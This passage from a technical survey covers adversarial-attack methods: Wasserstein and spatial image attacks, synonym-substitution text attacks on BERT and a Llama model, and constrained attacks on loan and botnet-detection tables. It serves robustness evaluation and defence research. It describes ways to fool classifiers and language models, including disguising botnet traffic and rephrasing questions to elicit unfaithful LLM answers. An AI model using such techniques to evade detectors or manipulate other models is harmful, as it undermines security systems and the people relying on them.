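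The entropy term causes this shortfall by using some of the budget on moves that cancel out. Suppose two neighbouring pixels hold 0.5 each and a plan swaps their contents. The swap uses 1 unit of the budget, but the image hasn't changed, so its true distance is 0. Wu and colleagues add that the entropy term grows with the number of pixels, while the squared error is close to zero whenever the proposed point is near or inside the ball. Larger images therefore need a smaller γ, which makes numerical failure more likely.

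The error harms PGD most when steps are small, because each projection then pulls the image back towards the original by more than the gradient step moved it away. The search stays near its starting point. Wu and colleagues found that PGD made progress only with large steps, which made the search erratic. On 100 MNIST digits with a budget of 0.5, its results had an average distance of 0.110, less than a quarter of the budget.

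The entropy term also explains why the changes in Wong and colleagues' attacks seemed to trace the shapes in the image, which they had taken for a property of Wasserstein attacks. When every pixel spreads mass evenly to its neighbours, the exchanges cancel in flat regions and leave a visible change only at edges. Wu and colleagues' more accurate attacks moved only a few pixels, and the shapes reappeared when they increased the entropy weight.

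### Searching over plans

Wu and colleagues simplify the projection by running PGD on the plan $P$ instead of the image, which they get by summing each column of $P$. This partial reparameterisation removes the column constraints, because any column totals are now acceptable. Each row must still meet its own total, but only the transport budget links the rows, so the projection again needs only one multiplier.

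They first tried Dykstra's algorithm, which alternates between the row totals and the budget, but it converged slowly. Their dual projection searches for λ by bisection instead. Let $G$ be the plan after a gradient step.

1. Pick a λ halfway between a lower and an upper bound.
2. Subtract $\lambda C_{ij}$ from every entry of $G$.
3. In each row, subtract the same amount from all entries and set negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that the row adds up to $x_i$.
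4. If the resulting plan costs more than the budget, λ becomes the new lower bound. Otherwise it becomes the upper bound.
5. Repeat until the bounds nearly meet, and use the upper one, which keeps the plan within the budget.

For example, an attack might start from the three-pixel image (1, 0, 0) with a budget of 0.5, where each unit of mass raises the loss by 0.2 on the second pixel and 0.8 on the third. A gradient step of size 1 changes the first row of the plan from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0.2, 0.8). Projecting with only the constraint that the row sums to 1 gives (0.6, 0, 0.4), which has a transport distance of 0.8 and is over the budget. Raising λ to 0.15 gives (0.75, 0, 0.25), which has a transport distance of exactly 0.5.

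Fifteen halvings were usually enough. With local moves, the work per halving grows in proportion to the number of pixels. The result is the nearest feasible plan, which may not give the nearest feasible image, since many plans lead to the same image. This matters little for an attack, because the same images are reachable either way and the search no longer drifts towards the centre.

### Frank-Wolfe: a linear problem instead of a projection

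The other attack of Wu and colleagues never projects. It uses the Frank-Wolfe method from 1956, which Bomze, Rinaldi and Zeffiro (2021), in *Frank-Wolfe and friends*, review. Each step approximates the loss by a linear function, finds the feasible point $v$ where that function is best, and moves part of the way there:

$$P^{t+1} = (1-\eta_t)\,P^t + \eta_t\, v.$$

If the feasible set is convex, the new point is always feasible, so the search never has to correct it. Bomze and colleagues note that the linear problem often takes less computation than a projection. But the method can converge slowly when the solution lies on the boundary. For a convex problem, the error after $k$ steps then shrinks only in proportion to $1/k$.

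For transport plans, the linear problem almost separates by pixel. For a given λ, all the mass of pixel $i$ should go wherever the gain in loss minus $\lambda C_{ij}$ is largest. In the three-pixel example, the right λ is 0.4. Sending mass to the third pixel then has a net gain of 0.8 − 2 × 0.4 = 0, the same as leaving it in place. The best plan leaves 0.75 of the mass in place and sends 0.25 to the third pixel, but λ alone doesn't determine this split. A rounding error can send all the mass to the third pixel, which takes four times the budget.

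Wu and colleagues remove these ties with a small entropy term, which makes the split unique. Unlike in projected Sinkhorn, the entropy weight doesn't affect how fast their bisection converges, and a fixed value of 0.001 worked on all three datasets. The step size follows a preset schedule, $\eta_t = 2/(t+1)$, whereas the step size in their PGD attack needs tuning.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, both attacks are much faster than projected Sinkhorn. One round of dual projection took a fifth to a seventh of the time of a projected Sinkhorn round, and solving the linear problem was two to three times faster than dual projection. On CIFAR-10, the strongest working setting of projected Sinkhorn also needed 79 rounds per projection, compared with 15 for dual projection, which made dual projection roughly 30 times faster per projection. On ImageNet, the advantage per round was only about twofold, and it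 disappeared on a different graphics card.

### The pixel range returns

Moving mass can push a pixel above its maximum value of 1. In the MNIST test, dual projection produced pixel values of up to 4.1, and in the worst image about 16% of the mass lay above the limit. Wong and colleagues' implementation clipped pixels that exceeded the limit. Clipping works for norm budgets, but under a transport budget it removes mass and leaves the distance undefined.

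Wu and colleagues add a limit on how much mass each pixel can receive, which brings back one multiplier per pixel. Solving this version takes a few hundred alternating rounds, so they apply it only once, to the finished plan. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, with ε = 0.2 on MNIST and 0.005 on the other two datasets. The ImageNet column covers 100 images, and the model's accuracy on them without attack was 72%.

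| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, projected Sinkhorn, strongest setting | 82.3 | 65.6 | 38.1 |
| PGD, dual projection | 13.3 | 3.4 | 7 |
| Frank-Wolfe | 16.9 | 3.7 | 7 |
| PGD, dual projection, pixel range ignored | 4.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Frank-Wolfe, pixel range ignored | 6.7 | 0.6 | 0 |

The comparison gives projected Sinkhorn an advantage, because its images weren't required to stay within the pixel range. The new attacks reduced the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to about 3% with a twentieth of the budget that Wong and colleagues needed.

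The final correction can weaken the attack. On an MNIST model trained against projected Sinkhorn, robust accuracy under the corrected Frank-Wolfe attack rose from 4.8% at a budget of 0.1 to 39.6% at 0.5. Without the correction, it fell from 0.8% to zero. A larger budget contains every example that a smaller one allows, so the model can't have become more robust. Instead, the search relied more and more on impossible pixel values, which the correction then removed. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) avoids the late correction with a constrained Sinkhorn iteration that projects directly onto the intersection of a transport ball and an ℓ∞ ball. It also reports that larger steps and a different gradient scaling made the attack much stronger.

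Models trained on the weak attack had little resistance to other attacks. The MNIST model above kept 86.5% accuracy under projected Sinkhorn at a budget of 0.5, but only 0.6% under dual projection. Wu and colleagues trained another model on Frank-Wolfe examples, and it kept at least 59.7% under every attack. The gap between the two training methods was narrower on CIFAR-10, at 41.2% against 56.8% for a budget of 0.005. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* reports that its defended model still failed against large shifts, rotations and blurring, the everyday changes that motivate a transport budget.

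### Bisection between a feasible and an infeasible point

Dual projection depends on the structure of transport plans. A cruder substitute only requires a way to check whether a point is feasible. Like HopSkipJump, it repeatedly halves the segment between a feasible point and an infeasible one until it finds a feasible point near the boundary.

Čermák and Adam (2021), in *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers*, search for adversarial examples by changing the values in a middle layer of a decoder, a network that generates images from a short list of numbers. These changes alter features such as the length of a bird's beak, and the decoder's output always stays within the pixel range. The search minimises either the ℓ2 distance or an approximate Wasserstein distance to the original image while keeping the classifier's decision wrong.

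Each iteration takes a gradient step that reduces the distance and, if the decision becomes correct, bisects back. It then moves slightly away from the boundary before the next step. If the model's margin changes by at most $L$ per unit of movement in that layer, the number of halvings is at most

$$\log_2 \frac{L\,\lVert p_{\text{new}} - p\rVert}{\delta},$$

where $p$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the current and proposed changes and δ is how far inside the boundary the result may lie. Čermák and Adam set δ so high that the first feasible midpoint always passes. Each test runs the rest of the decoder and the model once.

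On 90 MNIST digits, the Wasserstein version reached an average transport distance of 0.08 against a standard model, compared with 1.77 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Their attack minimises ℓ2 distance and did better on that measure, with 7.85 compared with 20.87 for the Wasserstein version. On ImageNet the transport plan was too large, so Čermák and Adam used only ℓ2.

Bisection cannot move the search along the boundary. Suppose the three-pixel search has reached (0.5, 0.5, 0), which uses the whole budget of 0.5. A step along the gradient immediately exceeds the budget, so bisection returns the same point. Dual projection gives about (0.57, 0.37, 0.07). It takes some mass back from the second pixel, which frees budget to move some to the third, and the gain in loss rises from 0.10 to 0.13. Čermák and Adam's inward move reduces this problem because the next step then starts with some budget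 unused. Their search also needs a misclassified starting point and can reach only images that the decoder can produce.

### A general constrained solver

Liang and colleagues drop projection and pass the problem to PyGRANSO, a general solver for constrained optimisation. The solver requires the loss and the constraints to be differentiable almost everywhere, and it computes their gradients automatically. At each iteration, it computes a direction that balances increasing the loss against reducing constraint violation. It stops when the violation and an estimate of the remaining progress are both below a tolerance.

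Thousands of separate pixel limits slow the solver down, so Liang and colleagues fold them into one constraint:

$$\big\lVert\, \big(\max(0,\,-x'),\ \max(0,\,x'-1)\big)\, \big\rVert_2 \le 0.$$

The left side is zero only if every pixel is within its range. The search also caps the loss just above the level at which the decision changes, because an uncapped loss can draw the solver away from the feasible set. The search briefly tries ten random starting points and continues from the most promising one.

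The tests covered the ℓ1, ℓ1.5, ℓ2, ℓ8 and ℓ∞ distances, and a perceptual distance that compares images by their features inside a pretrained network. On the standard norms, the solver roughly matched the version of PGD in AutoAttack. Under ℓ2, for example, a CIFAR-10 model had 81.0% robust accuracy against the solver and 81.1% against PGD. The solver's strength depended heavily on the loss it maximised. The model tested under ℓ∞ had 68.2% robust accuracy when the solver maximised the margin between classes, but 88.7% when it used cross-entropy, the usual training loss.

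The perceptual distance is the better test of the approach because it has no projection formula. The table covers 5,000 ImageNet photographs and attacks that maximise the margin.

| Attack | Results outside the budget | Feasible success |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual PGD, approximate projection | 0% | 38.5% |
| Penalty method | 0% | 97.0% |
| Penalty method, fast version | 41.6% | 56.8% |
| PyGRANSO with constraint folding | 0% | 100% |

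The budget of 0.5 was generous. On a sample of 85 images, the solver always found adversarial examples at much smaller distances, so a good attack ought to succeed on all of them. Liang and colleagues had no other attack to compare with for ℓ1.5 and ℓ8, so they checked the solver against its own results. They first found the smallest misleading change for each of 60 images, then attacked again with a budget 20% larger. The attack should always have succeeded, but under ℓ1.5 it failed on 13% of the images, so even a careful general solver can overstate robustness.

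It is also slow when maximising loss. Liang and colleagues report that it takes about ten times as long per image as AutoAttack's PGD, though it was usually faster than FAB at finding the smallest change. They consider it better suited to evaluation than to training. The final image may also break the limits by up to the solver's tolerance, so an evaluator should check it against the exact limits. The tolerance was 0.01 in their timing tests, which is not negligible beside an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03. A transport budget would fit the solver's requirements in principle, but each evaluation of the constraint would require solving a transport problem.

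### Budgets shared across a dataset

Two papers from 2025 use Wasserstein budgets differently. The mass is each example's probability in the dataset, and moving it means replacing that example with a changed one. The budget limits the average change over the data, so one image can change more if another changes less.

Suppose two images have their nearest adversarial examples at distances of 0.15 and 0.3. A limit of 0.1 per image allows neither attack. An average limit of 0.1 allows a total of 0.2, enough to move all of the first image's probability and one-sixth of the second's to their adversarial examples, for an error rate of 58%. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) allocates an average budget in this way. It collects candidate attack points for each example, refines them by bisection, and jointly chooses how much probability to move to each point. It contrasts this method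 with protocols such as AutoAttack, which move all of an example's probability to a single point.

*Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) applies a shared budget during training. Before each attack, it sets the budget for a small batch of images from the size of the loss gradients on that batch. A shared budget is useful for studying a model's average performance when the data shift, but an attack that stays within it can still change a single image more than a per-image limit would allow.

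## Rotations, shifts and word substitutions: searching over allowed transformations

The transport budgets in the previous section were too small to cover even a one-pixel shift of a digit. Searching over the shifts themselves tests such changes more directly. This is a form of reparameterisation in which the search variables are the settings of a transformation. Text attacks also build their candidates from a list of permitted moves, usually word substitutions. But a permitted substitution can still ruin a sentence, so these attacks need a filter as well.

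### One angle and two shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, attacked image classifiers by rotating each image around its centre by an angle θ and then shifting it by $(\delta u, \delta v)$ pixels. A pixel at $(u, v)$, measured from the centre, moves to

$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v.$$

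With θ = 30° and a shift of (3, 0), for example, the pixel at (10, 0) moves to about (11.7, 5). Most pixels land between grid positions, so the attack computes each new value as a weighted average of neighbouring ones and fills any empty space with black. Averages of values between 0 and 1 stay between 0 and 1, so the attack needs no separate step to keep pixels in range.

The only remaining limits are on the rotation angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts. Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image's width or height, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet photographs of 299 by 299 pixels. The feasible set is a three-dimensional box regardless of image size, and projecting onto it only requires clipping three numbers. No ordinary norm budget describes the same set, since even a one-pixel shift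 can produce the largest possible ℓ∞ change.

They compared three searches of this box:

- The grid search tries five values for each shift and 31 angles, which makes 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 combinations.
- Worst-of-10 draws ten settings at random and keeps the one on which the model does worst.
- The gradient search starts at a random setting and takes 200 PGD steps, each 1% of a setting's range.

The gradient search needs full access to the model, while the other two need only queries. The table gives the accuracy of models with standard training.

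| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random draw | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient, 200 steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random draws | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid, 775 points | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps worked about as well as trying one random transformation. The steps were long enough in total to cross the box of allowed rotations and shifts twice, so limited reach alone doesn't explain the result. On an ImageNet model trained with random rotations and shifts, accuracy was 66.0% without an attack, 66.1% under the gradient search and 32.9% under the grid search. An evaluator who ran only the gradient search would have concluded that rotations and shifts didn't reduce the model's accuracy.

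Engstrom and colleagues explain the failure by plotting the loss against the angle and one shift. The surface has many local maxima with low loss, and on MNIST it also has large flat regions where the gradient gives little guidance. The angles that fool a model often form several separate intervals, so a search that climbs from one angle can stop before reaching any of them. By contrast, Mądry and colleagues found that PGD runs on pixels ended at similar losses from many starting points.

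A gradient search seems more likely to get stuck at a local maximum when it has only three dimensions to search. As a rough calculation, if the loss at a flat point were equally likely to curve up or down in each direction, the point would be a local maximum one time in eight with three directions, and practically never with the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. A search over pixels can therefore nearly always keep climbing. In three dimensions, restarting helps more than climbing, and a gradient search that restarted ten times and kept the highest-loss setting it visited would do at least as well as the best of its ten starting points.

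The success of random draws depends on the share β of settings that fool the model on a given image. Ten draws find at least one such setting with probability $1-(1-\beta)^{10}$, which is 89% for β = 20% but 10% for β = 1%. Ten draws cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 20.1%. They would have cut it to $0.609^{10}$, or 0.7%, if every image had the same β, so vulnerability varies widely between images. Engstrom and colleagues found that most images had only a few adversarial grid points, but that a significant fraction had 20% or more.

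Robustness to small pixel changes doesn't carry over to rotations and shifts. An MNIST model trained against ℓ∞ attacks had 98.7% accuracy on unaltered digits but 1.2% under a grid search over rotations and shifts, which was lower than the standard model's accuracy under the same search.

### How the grid grows

A grid can miss adversarial settings that lie between its points, so accuracy under grid search is an upper limit on true robust accuracy. The grid spacing here was 2° for rotations, and for shifts it was 1.5 pixels on small images and 12 pixels on ImageNet. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) also found that grid search was the strongest attack on rotations and shifts. In some of its experiments, a finer grid of 7,500 transformations reduced accuracy only slightly further.

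With $m_i$ values for transformation $i$, the grid has $m_1 \times m_2 \times \dots \times m_k$ points. Halving the spacing of all three settings gives 9 × 9 × 61 = 4,941 points. Adding transformations is worse. Suppose we add scaling, shear and brightness with ten values each:

| Transformations | Grid points |
|---|---|
| Two shifts | 25 |
| Shifts and rotation | 775 |
| With scaling | 7,750 |
| With shear | 77,500 |
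| With brightness | 775,000 |

Leaving a transformation out of the search to save time can miss most of a model's weakness. On CIFAR-10, the standard model kept 66.2% accuracy when the grid covered only shifts and 24.7% when it covered only rotations, but 2.8% when it covered both. Random draws scale better than a grid because the number needed depends on β and not directly on the number of transformations. A grid over the pixels themselves is infeasible, since even two options for each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image would give about 10⁹²⁵ points.

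### Word substitutions and their filters

Text attacks also have too many candidates to check them all. If each word in a 20-word sentence has ten possible synonyms, there are 11²⁰, or about 7 × 10²⁰, versions of the sentence, including the original. The TextFooler attack therefore searches greedily. It ranks words by their influence on the model's confidence, then replaces them in that order until the model's decision changes.

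*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) lists four kinds of constraint that a text attack may impose. The changed text may have to keep its meaning, introduce no grammatical errors, share most of its characters with the original, or look unaltered to a reader. Which constraints apply depends on the setting. For example, people who knowingly share an altered document may not care if it looks altered.

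Attacks usually enforce meaning through embeddings, which represent words or sentences as vectors so that similar meanings lie close together. A filter accepts a substitution if the cosine of the angle between the two vectors is high enough. For vectors of length 1,

$$\lVert u - v\rVert_2^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta,$$

so a minimum cosine similarity is also a distance budget around the original word. TextFooler's minimum of 0.5 allows a distance of 1, while a minimum of 0.9 allows 0.45. Unlike the box of angles and shifts, though, this ball only approximates the rule that matters, which is whether people think the meaning has changed.

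To measure the gap, Morris and colleagues took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset, and had ten people rate each one. The judges scored their agreement that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28, and those of GeneticAttack, which evolves a population of candidates, averaged 2.70. In one film review, a "surprisingly romantic ride" became a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". The question's wording matters because people tend to call two texts similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ.

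Morris and colleagues proposed an average rating of 4 as the pass mark and chose the filter's thresholds in two steps:

1. They showed people pairs of words, asked whether replacing the first with the second generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and compared the average answers with the words' cosine similarity. From this they chose a minimum of 0.9.
2. With that minimum in place, they generated examples at sentence similarities of 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, and collected ten ratings for each of 100 examples per level. At 0.98, judges on average agreed that the meaning was preserved.

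They also added a grammar checker and named the resulting attack TFAdjusted, which uses the same search procedure as TextFooler. The table compares the two attacks on BERT, a language model they trained for each task. The task is to classify reviews as positive or negative in the first three datasets, and to judge how one sentence relates to another in SNLI and MNLI.

| | IMDB | Yelp | Movie Review | SNLI | MNLI |
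|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | – | – |
| Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | – | – |
| Success, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Success, TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Success without the word filter | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |
| Success without the sentence filter | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |

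Success fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. The word filter was the most restrictive part, and removing the grammar checker raised success by less than two points on every dataset. *RTD-Guard* (2026), a method for detecting adversarial text, still includes TFAdjusted among its four test attacks.

### Search, filter or model

An attack can fail because the model resists valid substitutions, because the filter rejects a valid adversarial example, or because the search never tries it. A success rate of 10.6% therefore doesn't show that the model resists valid substitutions on nearly 90% of reviews. Separating the three causes requires varying one while holding the others fixed.

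Morris and colleagues varied the search and the filter separately on the Movie Review dataset. With TextFooler's greedy search, tightening the filter cut the success rate from 91.1% (in this run) to 10.6%. Switching to GeneticAttack's search raised it only to 95.0% under the loose filter and 12.0% under the strict one, and took about 40 times as many queries under the loose filter and 160 times as many under the strict one. The higher success rate that TextFooler's paper reported over GeneticAttack therefore came from its looser filter, since GeneticAttack's search did slightly better when both used the same filter.

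The search matters much more when queries are scarce. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran TextFooler against BERT on the same kind of film reviews with a cap on queries. With the same model and filter throughout, TextFooler's success rate was 13.7% with 50 queries, 51.9% with 100 and 73.2% with 150.

A weak search can also make a defence look more effective than it is. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) attacked a text-retrieval model before and after adversarial training, using a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best candidates at each step. The training seemed to reduce attack success much more when the search was limited to 8 candidates, 8 variants of each and 128 steps than when the limits were 16, 16 and 512. The larger search can examine 16 times as many texts.

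The filter's effect is harder to isolate because nobody knows the true feasible set. A threshold chosen from average ratings will reject some substitutions that people would accept and pass some that they wouldn't. Morris and colleagues also say the Movie Review text is hard for the grammar checker to parse because it is all lower case, with punctuation split from words. They conclude only that models are relatively robust to *current* synonym attacks when the attacks must preserve meaning and grammar. A better search or a language model that rewrites whole phrases might find examples that these attacks miss.

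### Checks on validity in 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks still produce many texts that people don't accept as valid. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports a manual check in which only 7% of its examples preserved the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense, even though the attack did well on automatic measures. The attack drew many replacements from a masked language model, which predicts words that fit the surrounding text, and an antonym often fits as well as a synonym. The attack could also delete words, which probably explains much of the nonsense. The check covered one dataset, and nearly all the examples targeted a model with adversarial training, which may have forced the attack to make larger changes.

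Guo and colleagues tested whether altered texts keep their correct label, a weaker condition than preserving the meaning. Their attack, LBA, proposes random synonym swaps and uses estimates of text quality and of each word's importance to choose which ones to query. Ten volunteers labelled 50 altered texts from each of five attacks. On short film reviews, they chose the original label for 62.8% to 70.4% of the texts, depending on the attack, and LBA had the highest rate. On IMDB, whose reviews are about ten times as long, the range was 64.4% to 90.6%.

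With the same limit of 100 queries, LBA changed BERT's decision on 93.6% of the short reviews. If the 50 texts are typical, about 66% of attacks changed the model's decision but not the readers'. This estimate is rough because readers may also mislabel some unaltered reviews. GPT-4o correctly labeled 91.5% of the originals, but only 66.2% of the versions LBA altered with a limit of 50 queries.

*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) uses a stricter test. Its attacks rephrase a question that a language model must answer from a supplied document, and try to turn a faithful answer into an unfaithful one. A rephrasing counts only if another language model judges that it and the original question imply each other. Attacks that swap single words generate thousands of candidates, so checking every one this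 way would take too much computation. These attacks instead filter by cosine similarity during the search and apply the strict test to the final result.

As with any filter applied at the end, the search may spend its effort on candidates that fail. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using documents that contradict common knowledge, the two word-swapping attacks succeeded on 10.7% and 24.0% of questions. Two attacks in which a language model wrote the rephrasings succeeded on 32.1% and 60.7%. All four were run against the same model with the same final test, so the differences come from how they searched.

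Sharma and colleagues checked the judge by having two people review 150 examples. Cohen's kappa for agreement with the judge on equivalence was 0.68 for one reviewer and 0.64 for the other (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). This agreement is substantial, but the remaining disagreement is enough to shift a success rate by several percentage points.

### URET: sequences of transformations

Text and images each have their own attack tools. Eykholt, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *URET*, built a toolkit that applies one search to any input type for which the user can define transformations. It treats the possible inputs as the vertices of a graph and the transformations as edges between them. An attack is then a path from the original input to one that the model gets wrong. The usual configuration is a beam search:

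1. List the transformations available from each input in the current beam.
2. Rank them. The brute-force method applies every transformation and scores the result by the model's loss. Faster methods take an average score from a table built in advance, ask a trained model to predict the best move, or choose at random.
3. Keep the $k$ best results, where $k$ is the beam width.
4. Repeat until the decision changes or the path reaches its maximum length.

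After each transformation, the toolkit applies any rules the user has supplied. For instance, if one feature must equal the sum of two others, a function repairs the input by recomputing the sum. The result is feasible only if the user's transformations and rules are correct.

With $b$ transformations available at every step, there are $b^L$ sequences of length $L$. The brute-force beam search scores at most $b + (L-1)kb$ results, which grows only linearly with $L$. Eykholt and colleagues tested the toolkit on mortgage applications with seven changeable categories, which have 7, 8, 6, 2, 2, 2 and 2 possible values. If a move switches one category to another value, any record has 6 + 7 + 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 22 possible moves.

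| Maximum length L | Sequences of length L | Different changed records | Records scored with a beam of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 2 | 484 | 207 | 132 |
| 3 | 10,648 | 957 | 242 |
| 7 | 2.5 billion | 5,375 | 682 |

Most sequences of changes are redundant here, because changing two categories in either order gives the same record and a second change to the same category overwrites the first. Counting sequences therefore makes the problem look much harder than it is. The toolkit's general search is more useful for strings, where insertions and deletions keep producing new inputs. Eykholt and colleagues give a formula for the number of possible internet domain names, which comes to about 6 × 10⁹⁸.

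The search allowed two changes per mortgage application and used a beam of 5. Brute-force ranking changed the decision for 100% of applications on three of the five models, 92% on a decision tree and 58% on a gradient-boosted model. Random ranking changed 14% to 38%. The 58% could reflect either the model or the search, but here an evaluator could find out which by testing all 207 records, which would take a fraction of a second per application. Simulated annealing, a random search that accepts worse results less often over time, reached 97% on the decision tree, but it could make three changes instead of two.

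The categories the search could change included age, gender and race, which an applicant can't alter. The results help show whether a model depends on these features, but some of the successful attacks would fail if the search were limited to features an applicant can realistically change.

URET can also aim for a target found by another attack. In a test on a classifier of domain names, Eykholt and colleagues ran PGD on the 20 numerical features the classifier computes from each name, then searched for edits to the name that moved its real features in the same direction. The success rate of brute-force search fell from 85% to 56%, and the average time per name rose from 0.36 to 22.8 seconds. They suggest that some of PGD's targets did not match any possible name.

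The impossible feature vectors that PGD produced also made poor training examples. Without adversarial training, the classifier correctly classified 19% of adversarial names. Training on PGD's vectors raised this to 29% but cut ordinary accuracy from 92% to 82%. Training on real altered names instead raised accuracy on adversarial names to 45% and left ordinary accuracy at 92%.

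## Loan and botnet records: penalties, repair and evolutionary search

PGD can produce impossible records when rules link the columns of a table, much as it seems to have produced impossible targets for URET. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues compared three remedies on two such tables, one of loans and one of network traffic. They corrected PGD's results with a solver, built penalties and repair into PGD, and replaced gradients with an evolutionary search.

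### The two tables

LCLD comes from Lending Club's public records, which FraudBench also uses. Each row describes a loan the company made. The model uses what the company knew at the time of the request to predict whether the borrower will repay. CTU-13 contains traffic from a university campus, with packets, bytes and durations totaled for each port. The model separates botnet traffic from legitimate traffic.

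| | LCLD | CTU-13 |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 47 | 756 |
| Features the attacker cannot change | 19 | 324 |
| Rules linking features | 10 (3 linear, 7 non-linear) | 360 (326 linear, 34 non-linear) |
| Rows | 1.2 million | 198,000 |
| Share of rows in the harmful class | 20% | 0.7% |

The immutable loan features are those that Lending Club controls. Each loan feature is also limited to the range found in the training data, so a real applicant with a higher income than any in that data would break a rule. In CTU-13, an attacker can't reduce the number of connections, and no packet can exceed 1,500 bytes. Simonetto and colleagues specified these rules themselves, whereas some other attacks use rules learned from data.

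The attacks start from rows that the model classifies as harmful (bad loans or botnet traffic) and try to change them so that it classifies them as harmless. The loan model is much weaker than the botnet model. It ranks a bad loan above a good one only 72% of the time, while the botnet model ranks botnet traffic above legitimate traffic more than 99% of the time. Many loans therefore probably lie close to the loan model's decision boundary, where a small change is enough to switch their class.

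### The instalment equation

One of the loan rules links the amount $L$, the monthly interest rate $R$, the term $T$ in months and the instalment $I$. Each month the lender adds interest to the balance and subtracts the instalment, so after $T$ months the borrower owes

$$L(1+R)^T - I\,\frac{(1+R)^T - 1}{R}.$$

The loan ends when this reaches zero, which gives

$$I = L\,\frac{R(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1}.$$

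For 10,000 dollars at 1% a month over 36 months, $(1.01)^{36}$ is 1.4308, the fraction is 0.033214 and the instalment is 332.14 dollars. Raising the loan to 10,500 dollars requires an instalment of 348.75 dollars. An attack that changes only the loan amount produces a record whose instalment is 16.61 dollars too low.

With a fixed rate and term, the equation is linear in the amount and the instalment, but it becomes non-linear when the term can change too. Over 60 months, the instalment on 10,000 dollars falls to 222.44 dollars.

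### From rules to penalties

The penalties described earlier come from a small rule language by Simonetto and colleagues, which also covers strict inequalities and lists of permitted values. In the table below, τ is a tiny positive number and the examples use the loan record.

| Rule | Penalty | Example | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a \le b$ | $\max(0,\ a-b)$ | 14 open accounts out of 10 | 4 |
| $a < b$ | $\max(0,\ a-b+\tau)$ | 10 open out of 10, if some must be closed | τ |
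| $a = b$ | $\lvert a-b\rvert$ | 332.14 a month on 10,500 dollars | 16.61 |
| $a$ is one of $b_1, \dots, b_k$ | smallest $\lvert a-b_i\rvert$ | a term of 40 months instead of 36 or 60 | 4 |
| Both of two rules | sum of the penalties | the account and instalment errors above | 20.61 |
| Either of two rules | smaller penalty | the same errors, if one rule is enough | 4 |

These forms also cover conditional rules. In a table of web addresses, for example, an address containing "http" must also contain a slash. This means that either the count of "http" is zero or the count of slashes is positive, so the rule's penalty is the smaller of the penalties for those two conditions.

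The total penalty gives every rule a weight of 1, so the units matter. The instalment error adds 16.61 to the penalty in dollars but 1,661 in cents, which would far outweigh the account error. Scaling the features to a common range reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because some rules involve products and ratios.

### PGD with a solver and PGD with penalties

C-PGD subtracts the penalties from the loss and follows the gradient of the difference. Only convex penalties are included in that gradient, and a repair after each step handles the remaining rules. Simonetto and colleagues compared C-PGD with plain PGD, with PGD followed by the commercial solver Gurobi, and with their evolutionary attack, MoEvA2. Gurobi searched for a feasible record close to PGD's result and within the budget.

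The experiment attacked neural networks using 4,000 loans and all 389 botnet rows in the test set that the model had identified as botnet traffic. Features were scaled from 0 to 1, and the ℓ2 budget was 0.2 for loans and 4 for traffic. The table gives the percentage of rows for which each attack found a record that met the rules and budget, one that changed the model's decision, and one that did both.

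| Attack | LCLD: rules | LCLD: decision | LCLD: both | CTU-13: rules | CTU-13: decision | CTU-13: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0 | 22.20 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| PGD, then solver | 2.43 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C-PGD | 61.68 | 22.03 | 9.85 | 0 | 17.57 | 0 |
| MoEvA2 | 100 | 99.90 | 97.48 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If satisfying the rules and changing the decision were unrelated, C-PGD would do both on about 13.6% of loans. It did both on only 9.85%, which suggests that the two aims conflict. Increasing the iterations from 500 to 2,000 hardly helped, raising feasible success on LCLD from 8.88% to 10.75% and leaving it at zero on CTU-13.

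Simonetto and colleagues attribute the failure on CTU-13 to its 360 rules, whose penalties pull the search in different and sometimes opposite directions. Even if 360 independent rules each held 99% of the time, all of them would hold at once only 2.7% of the time.

### Why a late correction undoes an attack

The solver found a feasible record for every botnet row, but the model classified all of these records correctly. A simple loan model shows how this can happen.

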